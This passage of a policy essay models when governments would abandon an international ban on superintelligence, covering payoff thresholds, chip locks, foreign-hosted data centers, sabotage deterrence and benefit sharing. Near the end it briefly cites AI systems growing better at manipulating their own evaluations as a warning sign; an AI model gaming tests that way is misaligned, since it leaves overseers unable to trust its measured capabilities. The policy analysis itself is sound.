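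If it leaves, it pays a price in sanctions, *s*, and takes a gamble. It has a chance *p* of winning the race to superintelligence, and a chance *q* that its success turns into a catastrophe. The prize is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *L*. If it does not win, it lives in a world without the ban, worth *d* a year. Leaving is therefore worth:

*p*[(1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*] + (1 − *p*)*d*/(1 − δ) − *s*

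Suppose that a year of cooperation is worth 1, a year after its collapse is worth 0.4, and sanctions subtract 1. The government gives next year a weight of 0.9, values the prize at 50 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. These numbers are invented, so they are useful only for seeing how the results change when the numbers do.

Staying is then worth 10. If the government sees no risk of catastrophe, leaving is worth 3 + 46*p*, which exceeds 10 once its chance of winning, *p*, is above about 0.15. If it sees a 30 percent risk, leaving is worth only 3 + *p*, so it would stay even if it were certain to win.

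The government may also fear that its rival will leave first. If it thinks the chance of this is one-half, and expects to get nothing if it is beaten, staying is worth only 5. With no risk of catastrophe, leaving would then be the better choice once the chance of winning passed about 0.04. The table gives the chance of winning above which leaving is better.

| Risk that success is a catastrophe | If the rival stays | If the rival leaves first with probability 0.5 |
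|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 5 percent | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 15 percent | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 25 percent | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 30 percent | Leaving never pays | Leaving never pays |

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited by Aarne and Petrie, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. At that level, fear of catastrophe would hardly affect the decision to leave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk for a state that races, which doubles the threshold for leaving. Above about 26 percent, a state never gains by leaving as long as its rival stays.

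The very low thresholds in the last column depend partly on the assumption that a state that stays and is beaten gets nothing, while a state that leaves and loses still gets 0.4 a year. If losing the race were equally bad in both cases, the threshold with no risk of catastrophe would be about 0.12 instead of 0.04. A shorter horizon works in the other direction. A leader who gave next year a weight of 0.8 would leave a stable ban at a chance of about 0.08.

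Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a similar model. They value victory at 1.5 times cooperation and put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 10 percent. Under those assumptions, a state would need a 74 percent chance of winning for leaving to be the better choice. In the example above, however, victory is worth five times as much as cooperation, and Aarne and Petrie warn that defection becomes extremely tempting once victory is worth twice as much as cooperation.

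Aarne and Petrie also make a mistake that matters for larger prizes. They write that cooperation is stable at any odds of winning when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of victory relative to cooperation. Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. If victory is worth five times as much as cooperation, the risk must exceed 80 percent, not 20. The figure in the example above is only 26 percent because catastrophe is much worse than losing the race in that example, whereas Aarne and Petrie value both at zero.

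Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if governments believe that losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the gain from winning. When they fear it less, the outcome depends on the gap between the countries. A leader may prefer to pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues describe their work as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its conclusion depends on what the governments concerned believe, which nobody has measured.

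### Chips that need other states' approval

Sanctions alone would not keep a government in the ban if it saw no risk of catastrophe and an even chance of winning. In the example, the harm from sanctions would have to exceed the value of 17 years of cooperation. Proposals for stronger restraints are therefore mostly meant to lower the chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor, which could check what the chip was doing and refuse, for example, a training run above a set limit. Several states would have to sign any change to the rules cryptographically. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip that had not received a new one would lock. A majority of the states could extend the old version, so that no single state could force concessions from the others by refusing to sign.

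Locks built into chips are attractive because they would keep a state from abandoning the agreement suddenly. After a government gave notice of withdrawal, its chips would still enforce the ban until it defeated the locks or made new chips without them. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Either route would take time, giving the other parties a chance to react.

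A state might secretly learn to defeat the locks. Its own chips would then be free while everybody else's stayed restricted, and it could refuse to approve any change that released the others. Aarne and Petrie worry that a software flaw might unlock very many chips at once. They think an agreement with inspections but no locks would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected a breach. But a collapse would be more dangerous without locks, because all the computing power the ban had held back would become available the day the ban ended, and the race that followed could be very fast.

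The technology is also unfinished. The first report in the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists unsolved technical problems and predicts that early versions will compromise on security.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a related idea, in which a country's AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure would degrade automatically if credible evidence showed that it had broken its promise. The country could get around this by training new systems without the trigger. That work could itself set off the degradation, but only if somebody detected it, and the threat would do little to deter a state that expected its new system to make the old ones obsolete.

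### Hardware on foreign soil

A simpler method, which Scher and colleagues also described, is to keep the hardware where others can reach it. The AI Futures Project included this in its Plan A proposal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, explained it in a July 2026 interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The summary describes American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's data centers without bloodshed or starting a world war. The rival could also hold kill switches for new chips.

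Either method would make the computing power built during the agreement useless to whichever side broke it. The summary puts the cost of verification hardware at 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center, so money would not be the main obstacle.

But kill switches can help a state that breaks the agreement. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model could shut down its rival's chips on the day it announced its exit, increasing its own chance of winning. Both sides could keep a reserve of chips without switches as insurance, but then each would have the means to cheat. Foreign data centers carry less of this risk, since destroying one is slower and more visible, but neither country would readily put its most valuable computers within the other's reach. A state could also copy its models home before leaving. It could then run them on fewer chips, but it would lack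 the computing power to train much better ones.

### Sabotage and strikes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that doesn't require a treaty. They argue that AI projects are already vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, so major powers may deter one another from building superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and say they are analyzing the threat of attacks, not advocating them.

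Rivals could still threaten sabotage after a state withdrew, and the threat would not require the departing state to hand over anything. If rivals could wreck half of all attempts, a government would need about twice the chance of success for leaving to be worthwhile. Sabotage also addresses a weakness in the usual threat, which is to respond to cheating by racing too. Gan shows that a state may not carry out that threat if it thinks the race would probably end in disaster. In his model, a leader facing an 80 percent risk of catastrophe in a race would rather keep waiting than restart, at least for the first six months of the pause.

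*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what deterrence by sabotage requires. Governments need red lines that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out sabotage. AI projects must be secure enough to keep out thieves and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt. No government would want to leave its most important project that exposed. If AI greatly improves cyber defense and surveillance, covert sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, a situation it considers dangerously unstable.

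Threatening strikes would be much riskier between the United States and China than it was against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to answer with. For the threats to work, each government would have to believe that the other would risk nuclear war over a training run. A strike on a data center might also come too late, because a finished model could have been copied to many other places before the missiles arrived.

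Sabotage and a treaty are also in some tension, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and a rival's military could use the same information to choose targets. Iranian lawmakers have made that complaint about the IAEA, with limited justification. A state that feared it might be the next target would have a reason to hide some of its chips.

### Sharing the benefits

Other proposals would make staying more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that good verification can calm a race in its early stages but still fail near the end. If a country learns that its rival is close to success, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes a mechanism for sharing the prize, so that coming second is less terrible.

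In the example above, halving the value of the prize would raise the threshold for leaving a stable ban from 0.15 to about 0.33. Increasing the yearly value of cooperation by half would raise the threshold to about 0.26. A state that could count on a share of the prize even if it lost would have less reason to leave out of fear that its rival would leave first.

The winner would have to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it. Other states could not rely on courts or sanctions to restrain a state whose superintelligence obeyed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing models as they appear, in a protected form that recipients could run privately and the owner could not take back. Recipients would then keep the copies they had even if the owner later broke its promise.

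However, sharing the ability to build advanced AI would narrow the gap between rivals, and on Gan's figures a narrower gap leaves less time to answer a breach. Negotiators would do better to share the uses of permitted models, such as medical research, but not training methods. Joint safety research looks more useful still. In Gan's example, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating for 18.9 months. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, this rises to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, still well short of the five years that Plan A's pause would have to last.

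### Why give notice at all?

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how a state can break a treaty for years without leaving it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became one of its three depositaries. It never withdrew under the convention's supreme-interest clause, but it expanded its work on germ weapons and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

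In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

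Leaving the Biological Weapons Convention would have given the United States a reason to restart the offensive program it had given up in 1969. By staying, Soviet leaders kept the Americans bound and their own weapons secret, as Russia later did with the 9M729 missile. A government close to superintelligence would gain even more from silence, because a withdrawal notice would give its rivals a deadline for sabotaging its project or restarting their own.

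In the payoff example, suppose a government sees no risk of catastrophe and has a 30 percent chance of winning if it works in secret, but only 15 percent if it gives notice and its rivals react. Leaving openly is worth 9.9, slightly less than staying, and cheating is worth 16.8 if nobody notices. Suppose also that the other parties could stop the project whenever they discovered it, leaving the cheat with sanctions and a collapsed ban, an outcome worth 3. They would then need about an even chance of catching the project in time to deter cheating. Gan's example requires only a 32 percent chance, because his prize is smaller relative to cooperation. At 32 percent, a breakout would still go undetected or be caught too late about two times in three.

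An AI ban would probably have better inspections than the biological convention, which had none. Large data centers are visible from space. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in sites big enough for governments to declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open ones. That argument is weaker during a complete pause, when a slow secret project would eventually pass the open ones. Research on better methods would be hardest to detect, because a state could hide it in an ordinary university or company, much as germ weapons research was hidden in a pharmaceutical enterprise.

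Some governments would still give notice of withdrawal. A government that could not hide its data centers would lose little by giving notice, and one with a free press and many employees who object to a secret program might expect a leak. A state might also announce its exit early to bargain, or to respond to a rival's cheating without cheating itself. The United States left the ABM Treaty openly when its first interceptor was still 31 months away, so it had no approaching breakthrough to conceal. A supreme-interest clause is useful in such cases but offers little to a government that expects to succeed within weeks.

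### Knowing that a breakthrough is near

A government's decision to leave a ban would depend on its belief that a breakthrough was near, and that belief could be wrong. Experts whom Scher and colleagues cite gave median dates from 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, even though missiles, unlike an AI breakthrough, were a known technology that could be counted. AI companies that want government money also have reasons to say that success is close, and officials who want to leave a ban have reasons to believe them.

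Roussel and colleagues find that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is within reach widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. When both sides are sure, a trailing state is more likely to gamble.

But the last stage could be short. In Gan's model of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a full-speed program takes 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It reaches the halfway point on his capability scale after about 15 months and the end about three months later. A state that waited until the halfway point to give notice would still be bound by the treaty when its program succeeded, even under Finke's four-month notice period. A rival that began looking for evidence at that point would have less than three months to find it and act.

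Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would therefore have governments agree in advance on warning signs that would lead them to slow or pause specified kinds of development. For example, AI systems might take over a rapidly growing share of AI research, or become much better at manipulating the tests meant to evaluate them. She expects only enough verification to make cheating detectable and harmful to the cheater. Agreed signs would give inspectors something to look for before a finished system existed, and the parties would not have to argue over what counts as an extraordinary event when they had little time left to act.

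A government would also take the same signs as evidence that a breakthrough was near. In the payoff example, suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and thinks that its rival will stay in the ban. Evidence that raised its estimate of its own chances from 10 to 30 percent would be enough to make it leave. If the evidence also raised its estimate of the risk to 25 percent, it would stay.
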